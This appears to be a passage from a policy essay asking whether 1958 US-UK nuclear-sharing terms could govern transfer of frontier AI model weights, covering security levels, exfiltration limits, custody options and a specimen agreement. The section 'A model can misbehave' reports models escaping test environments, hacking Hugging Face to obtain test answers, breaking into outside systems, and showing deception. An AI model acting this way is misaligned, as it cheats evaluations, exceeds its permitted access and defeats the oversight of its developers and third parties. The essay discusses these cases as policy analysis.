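Under the Mutual Defence Agreement, Los Alamos could in principle give British warhead scientists at Aldermaston the results of a weapon calculation that the model had helped with, subject to the usual approvals, but this would not entitle them to the model itself.

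Britain has some of the infrastructure needed to host a model. In September 2025 the UK government announced a deal with Google Cloud for sharing classified information with the United States. A secure network of this kind could make hosting easier, but the deal is not evidence that Britain has received the weights of a restricted model.

Allies may also lack the computing power they need. The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission links its supercomputers for AI research. Sofi (2026), in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs*, notes that the programme signed agreements with 24 organisations in December 2025, all of them American, while Britain and Australia got one vague sentence about possible collaboration. Sofi mainly discusses training new models, which takes far more computing power than running an existing one. Britain could probably buy enough machines to run a single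 frontier model for a few thousand officials, but it would need many more to retrain the model or keep up with its successors.

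## Would the 1958 terms work for model weights?

Nobody appears to have proposed the Mutual Defence Agreement as a model for sharing weights. The closest published idea is Sofi's plan to open the US Energy Department's AI supercomputers to Britain and Australia. The governments would approve access in advance for agreed subjects such as quantum computing, review other research case by case and notify Congress of the largest allocations. They would monitor how allies used the machines, ban transfers to third countries and agree termination clauses. Several of these terms resemble the Agreement's, but the plan covers computing power and models that allies train themselves, not the weights of an American company's model.

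The case for borrowing the 1958 terms runs as follows:

1. The terms made it acceptably safe and useful for the United States to share weapon designs with Britain.
2. Weights resemble weapon designs in the respects that made the terms work.
3. Similar terms would therefore make it acceptably safe and useful to share weights.

### Did the terms make sharing safe?

Both governments have kept the arrangement for 68 years. American officials presumably know of leaks that have not been made public, and they have continued to share weapon design information.

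The partnership may have lasted for reasons other than its terms. Many of the scientists had known each other since the war, Congress had chosen the partner with care, and the Soviet Union already had hydrogen bombs. The same terms might have failed with a careless ally.

The terms had some practical effect, mainly because the supplier could refuse the next request. But this shows only that they helped a partnership that already had many other advantages. A government that copied them for AI would need similar conditions, including a main adversary that was not far behind.

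How much China would gain from leaked weights depends on the model. The German Marshall Fund reports that the best Chinese models do most of what Claude Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. A leak of Fable's weights would therefore give China little, but a leak of Mythos 5, the version without Fable's safeguards, could give it much more.

### How weights differ from weapon designs

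Weights and weapon designs are both information, so nobody can recall a copy once an enemy has it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reports at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Weights and designs are also far cheaper to steal than to create. RAND cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

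The most important difference is that a thief needs much less to use stolen weights than to use a stolen warhead design. Someone who stole the drawings of an American warhead in 1958 would still have needed plutonium, factories and skilled workers to build it. RAND listed only two things that someone who steals weights would still need, which are enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. It estimated the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

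Running a very large model takes many specialised AI chips. The Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 for its Kimi K3 model, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability. The paper concludes that a country that wants a fallback needs the weights, but that the weights alone are not enough. Still, a buyer can get chips or rent them by the hour, which is not possible with a plutonium factory. In readiness for use, weights are closer to the complete weapon that Article V.B forbids the two countries to transfer than to the drawings that Article II.B lets them exchange.

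Copying the ban word for word would not be enough, though, because the UK Government's 1958 text defines an atomic weapon by its "principal purpose", and a general-purpose model that drafts letters and repairs software has none. New drafters would have to define what is banned either by its purpose or by what the recipient could do with it on the first day. The second test seems better, because a dangerous ability is no safer because the same file also has many harmless uses.

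#### A terabyte is hard to memorise

In one respect weights are easier to guard than designs. A model with a trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights, occupies a terabyte if the developer stores each number in one byte:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would fill two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, but nobody could memorize it. Klaus Fuchs, by contrast, could carry the main ideas of a bomb out of Los Alamos in his head, where a guard's search could not find them.

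The size also gives defenders time. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so a thief with an ordinary fast connection of one billion bits a second could copy the file in about 2 hours 13 minutes. If the hardware let out only one million bits a second, copying it would take about 93 days. That limit would still allow roughly forty pages of text a second, so legitimate users who wanted only text would hardly notice it. RAND recommends limits of this kind, although the experts it interviewed were split between some who thought them extremely useful and others who thought they would not work and would badly hamper legitimate users.

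#### Private owners

The AEC held American weapon designs, so the US government could share them without asking a company. Frontier weights, by contrast, belong to companies. The 1958 agreement includes a partial precedent for this situation, Westinghouse's sale of a submarine reactor, which the US government authorised on terms it accepted.

An AI developer may also want terms of its own. RUSI reports that Anthropic and the US Defense Department disputed the use of Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the government then designated the company a supply chain risk. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that this conflict does not arise when the government controls the weights. The paper also reports that in October 2025 OpenAI proposed infrastructure on which the US government could run frontier AI outside the constraints of the big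 cloud companies.

If Britain received the weights, it would gain the same freedom from the developer, which could no longer see how British forces used its model or refuse to serve them. The two governments would therefore need a contract with the developer as well as a treaty, and the developer would need a real right to say no.

#### Secrets that age quickly

Anthropic's restricted model went through three versions between April and September 2026. Rivals also catch up. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing an AI ability falls after someone has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so that more actors find it worth acquiring.

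If models soon went out of date, a leak would do less lasting harm, but Britain would also get less from a single transfer. It would need a steady supply of new models, and Congress could not spend sixty days of session reviewing each one. The sensible course would be to copy Eisenhower's 1959 order, under which the president approved an agreement once and two agencies then judged each exchange.

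Age reduces the danger of some abilities more than others. Programmers repair known software flaws, so an old model gradually becomes less useful for hacking. But an old model that could help someone make a dangerous virus would stay dangerous even after many better models had appeared.

#### Deletion

Inspectors cannot prove that a government has kept no copy of a file, because they would have to search every drive and backup it owns, including hidden ones. The Agreement avoids this problem by never requiring Britain to return or destroy a design.

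Encryption offers a partial solution. If Britain received only encrypted weights and special chips held the key, destroying the key would make every encrypted copy useless. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly favoured a related method, confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts data only inside a protected area. In mid-2024, RAND expected it to be feasible soon but did not yet consider it ready for everyday use. The method would also fail if someone had already extracted an unencrypted copy.

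#### Would Britain pass a progress test?

The preamble to the 1958 agreement records that "both countries have made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". A British minister would find it hard to sign a similar sentence about frontier AI. *With a New 'Tech Special Relationship'* (2025), from the Washington research centre CNAS, puts Britain's share of the world's AI computing power at 3 per cent and America's at 75 per cent. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* argues that Britain cannot and should not compete in training frontier models, because it lacks the money, land and energy.

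Some evidence points the other way. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reports that Cosine, a company in the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme, is training a frontier coding model called Lumen Sovereign. Britain also has DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought, though the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), at Cambridge, uses it as its example of excellent British research that ends up foreign-owned, leaving the country with influence but no control.

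One coding model would fall well short of the Joint Committee's 1958 standard. The test was meant to avoid creating new nuclear powers, and that reason applies awkwardly to model weights. Giving Britain a model it could not have built would give it that model's abilities, but weights alone would not teach it to train the next model. A test of whether Britain can protect and run a model would fit the risk better than a test of whether it can build one.

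#### What Britain could offer

Britain can probably contribute most by testing and criticising American models. AISI has tested frontier models for years, and Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, thought the British government might be ahead of the American one in the most sensitive security evaluations. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts more than 12,500 people in the AI assurance industry that has grown up around the institute. British agencies could also report what a model found in their secret networks, which no American company can examine.

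This resembles the peer review that British warhead scientists provide, but Washington may want more. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the White House no longer considers shared values and security interests enough, and now asks how partners can help the United States win the AI race. British ministers seem to have drawn the same conclusion. In *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, the UK government promises to back a few strengths "so crucial that we can never be cut out". Testing is a British strength, but the White House suspended AISI's early access for a time in autumn 2026, so it evidently did not consider British testing indispensable.

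#### A model can misbehave

Unlike a warhead drawing, a model can take actions, including ones its developer did not intend. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, describes how models that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their test. Anthropic then reviewed its tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI had left an opening by switching safeguards off, and Anthropic had left one by misconfiguring environments that should have been sealed.

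The same month, testing revealed alarming behaviour by Mythos 5, the model allies had been anxious to get. AISI said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

The 1958 security clauses guard against people who might leak secrets. A transfer of weights would also need controls on the model itself. Article IV makes the recipient responsible for whatever it receives and provides no warranty. Those terms are fair for a drawing that British engineers can check line by line, but much less fair for a model whose developer may know of dangerous behaviour that a new owner could take months to discover.

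Weights therefore resemble designs in that they can be copied and cannot be recalled, but they lack most of the features that made designs tolerable to share, so the simple form of the argument fails. Negotiators might still be able to repair the terms, starting with the standard of security.

### How secure would the weights have to be?

RAND's 2024 study supplied the vocabulary that most people now use for this question. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies, and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. The two lowest cover basic and good commercial practice. The other three matter more for a government:

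| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Few copies, held centrally; an interface that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers of security |

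RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts agreed much less about the upper levels than the lower ones. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to give at most a few dozen people access to the weights, but others thought that limit unnecessary or unworkable.

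Companies have improved their security since then, though not to the level a government would want. In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met SL3. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. It also describes a reported breach that April, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company launched the restricted programme.

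Work on SL5 has moved from a definition towards a specification. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants from AI companies, government, data centres and chip suppliers. In May 2026 Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Its *Threat model* treats misaligned or compromised models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as "a distinct form of insider threat". Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach the level that his RAND study defined.

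Somebody would have to pay for the security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies will underinvest because each extra layer costs them much more, while the benefit spreads across society. It also argues that only governments have the powers and secure sites that SL5 requires, and that any lasting international scheme needs governments to deal with each other because companies cannot conduct foreign relations. A later RAND study sets out several ways to enforce standards at home, including a government regime for high-risk developers, authorisation of companies that supply federal agencies, and certification by an industry body.

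Copying Article VI.A would create a problem because the article ties the minimum security standard to the Agreement's starting date. The same formula today would set the minimum at about SL3, which is not designed to stop a foreign intelligence service. A new agreement would have to name a level instead of a date.

An agreement to share model weights would also have to hold the American developer to its security standard. A thief will go for the least protected copy, and the weights might well be safer at a British military site than at the company that made them. British negotiators could reasonably refuse to accept blame for a leak unless the American copies met the same standard.

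### A specimen arrangement

The terms below would cover transferring one restricted model to the British government for use on a classified network. They assume the developer has agreed to supply it.

| Clause | Specimen term | Compared with the 1958 text |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | The United States may authorise the developer to supply one named model if it determines that this will promote American security without unreasonable risk, and that Britain can protect and run the model. | Altered: keeps the test in Article I but drops substantial progress |
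| Permitted use | Britain will use the model only for defence, and to protect government and essential networks, in the mutual interests of the two countries. It will not train another model on the outputs. | Altered from Article V.C |
| Security floor | Both governments and the developer will protect every copy at SL4 or better, move to SL5 by an agreed date and admit each other's inspectors. | Altered from Article VI.A; inspections are new |
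| Staff access | No more than thirty named people may work on the machines that hold the weights, always in pairs. Their access ends with their task. Everyone else will use an interface that cannot copy the file. | Altered from Article VI.C |
| Third-party rule | Britain will not transfer the weights to another nation or international organisation, or let it use the model, without American authorisation. | Carried over from Article VII |
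| Return of findings | Britain will send its test results to the US government and the developer every month. It will report within a day any attempt by the model to evade its controls. | New |
| Responsibility | The developer will disclose all known dangerous behaviour before the transfer. Britain is then responsible for how it uses the model. | Altered from Article IV |
| Expiry and deletion | The decryption key will work for twelve months, and the United States cannot cancel it sooner. Britain will then destroy the key and the storage devices in front of American inspectors. | New |

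Only the third-party rule would work for model weights almost unchanged. It already forbids a recipient to let another nation use shared equipment, so it would stop Britain from sending France the weights or running the model for France. The rule would allow Britain to use the model to find a flaw in widely used software and then tell the software's maker, because the maker would not receive the model or get to use it.

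The limit on staff follows one side of the dispute among RAND's experts. The rule that access ends with the task comes from *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). That paper is about independent evaluators, not governments, but one of the risks it lists, access that continues after the need for it has ended, applies equally to a British official who changes jobs.

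Permitted use would probably take the longest to negotiate. Britain would want to retrain the model on its own secrets, such as recordings of submarines, and nobody could then separate the British data from the American weights. Sofi would let allies control the models they train on their own military data, with technical safeguards against American access. An American developer would be unlikely to accept this for a model built on its own weights. The specimen therefore leaves retraining out, and the governments would have to agree on it case by case.

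A twelve-month key is a compromise. Britain fears another sudden loss of access like the one in June 2026, and this key would keep working during a dispute. The United States fears losing control permanently, and it could decide each year whether to renew the key. If Britain broke its promises, the United States could refuse to share the next model. That sanction should work faster than it does with warheads, because a British ministry stuck with an old model would feel the loss within months.

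The requirement to delete the weights remains the weakest clause, because inspectors could watch Britain destroy the storage devices and still not know whether an unencrypted copy existed elsewhere. The United States could accept this risk for a model whose main danger was hacking, since that danger fades as programmers fix the flaws in their software. It should refuse the risk for a model that gave serious help with biological weapons.

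### Four ways to share

Even a well-drafted agreement on weights might be unnecessary. In 1958 the United States could not teach British designers to build a better warhead without showing them how, but a company can now let British officials use a model while keeping the file. Anyone who favours sending the weights has to explain why the alternatives are not good enough:

| Option | What Britain gets | Who can stop it | Main weakness |
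|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer of weights | A copy to run, alter and keep | Only Britain | The United States cannot undo it |
| Weights in Britain under American custody | A model for secret work | American custodians | Britain lets foreign staff into a secret site |
| Hosted access with guaranteed continuity | The newest model, over a network | The supplier, after agreed notice | The guarantee is only a promise |
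| Test results and safety knowledge | Early warning and better defences | Whichever side holds the results | Britain gets no working model |

Full transfer is the only option that would survive a complete break with Washington. *Sovereign by necessity?* gives similar advice for open-weight models: dependent countries should keep the weights they have lawfully obtained, and the machines to run them, in case a government later restricts the supply. A copy of a restricted American model would keep working, but newer models would overtake it, so Britain would gain perhaps a year or two to find a replacement.

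American custody of the weights would work like American custody of the bombs that the United States guarded on RAF airfields. American staff would control the machines or their keys, and British officials would send requests from inside an isolated network. British users would probably dislike the restrictions, as the RAF did. They would also worry about secrecy because the Americans would be guarding machines that processed British secrets, a problem that did not arise with the bombs. Confidential computing might protect both sides by hiding the weights from the British and the requests from the Americans.

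Britain would still rely on American technology. According to a February 2026 Lawfare article, advanced chips, frontier models and cloud systems often remain under American control even when a local company builds and runs the facility. But a machine already installed in Britain, with a working key, would be much harder to switch off than an account on a server in Virginia.

For ordinary government work, hosted access is the cheapest choice and always offers the newest model. CNAS (2026) advises American companies and officials to redefine sovereignty as "continuity under crisis" instead of control over where computers are located. But a company cannot guarantee continuity alone. No contract with Anthropic would have protected Britain from the export controls of June 2026. The US government would have to make its own commitment, such as granting named British agencies a standing export licence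 and promising ninety days' notice before withdrawing it.

Britain could not enforce that promise in court, any more than it can enforce the Agreement. The promise would still have some value, because an official who wanted to cut Britain off would have to break a written commitment to an ally rather than just send a letter to a company. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* argues that Britain should not accept a world in which Washington can withdraw frontier AI at a few hours' notice. A notice period would address that complaint, but Britain would still depend on Washington for access.

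Sharing only test results and safety knowledge carries the least risk, and the US and UK have already begun to do it. Their AI institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and model access, and exchange staff, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Joint working groups do much the same for warheads. A method for detecting deception in a model could be as useful to the other country as a method for measuring an explosion, and neither gives the recipient a weapon.

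The United States would lose something by stopping. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust governments would need in a shared emergency, without slowing frontier model development. The weakness of this option for Britain is that knowing a model can find a flaw in a hospital network does not repair the network.

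Britain and the United States should probably combine the last three. They could strengthen the arrangements for exchanging test results immediately, since this requires no new technology. A notice period for hosted access would need only a political decision in Washington. Once confidential computing is reliable enough, American custody would suit the small amount of work too secret for a hosted service. Full transfer would mainly add protection against an American decision to stop helping, and a president would have little reason to give Britain that protection unless Britain had something scarce to offer in return.

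### Building models together

Allies could largely avoid the question of transferring weights if they owned a model jointly from the start. Belfield proposes a US-led partnership in which allied governments and companies would train frontier models together in highly secure facilities. It would begin with a pilot project, grow as the pilot succeeded, absorb the remaining private projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield expects this partnership to be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by a single company or country, and suggests attracting members by offering access to scarce chips.

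The proposal assumes that progress will keep requiring more and more computing power, until almost no company can afford training. Belfield accepts that the case is weaker if that assumption is wrong. The proposal has also become politically harder since 2024, because American companies are still paying for frontier training themselves and Washington has become more protective of the resulting models.

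The McMahon Act of 1946 cut Britain off from the results of the wartime bomb project, so any government that joins Belfield's partnership should agree beforehand on who keeps the weights if the partners separate. A member with a complete copy on its own soil would be in a much stronger position than Britain was then.

Zelikow and colleagues want a coalition with a narrower job. Its members would assess what hostile states and other dangerous users could do with the most advanced AI, develop countermeasures and prepare their societies. It would have a small core, a "coalition of the ready, willing, and able", and a wider group of suppliers and safety institutes. This work is closer to the Agreement than a joint training project is, because Article II.A also covers defence plans and the evaluation of enemy capabilities. It would also suit Britain, which is better at testing models than at building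 them.

The coalition could do much, but not all, of this work without moving weights between countries. Zelikow and colleagues expect some countermeasures to require governments to combine classified data with frontier models. Britain would not want to send its most secret data to an American company's servers, so keeping the weights in Britain under American custody would become more attractive.

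Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey would leave the United States out. They argue that a country such as Sweden must now choose between depending on foreign models and falling behind, and that mid-sized economies could avoid this choice by pooling chips, energy, researchers and data to train their own. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon electricity. They consider access alone insufficient because a customer has no say in how a developer trains a model or what behaviour the training rewards.

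Their plan depends partly on distributed training, in which data centres in different countries work on the same model. This would help with the shortage of European sites that have enough electricity for a frontier project, but it would not give Europe more chips. Europe has about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect a large gap to remain through 2030. They also acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated the newest distributed training methods at the scale of the largest models.

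Going alone would be harder still. *Britain doesn't need a $1 trillion company, it needs a trillion-dollar system*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, puts the cost of sovereign British infrastructure, including a share in chip factories, at £10 billion initially and £2 billion a year after that. The four largest American technology companies each spend far more than that every year, so the money would buy a useful reserve but wouldn't put Britain at the frontier.

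A pooled model that was a year behind could still keep essential services running if Washington cut off access. It might also improve the bargaining position of the countries sharing it, as Britain's own hydrogen bomb did in 1958. But Britain already had that bomb when Congress agreed to share designs, whereas a group of countries starting now would have to catch up with companies that replace their best models every few months.
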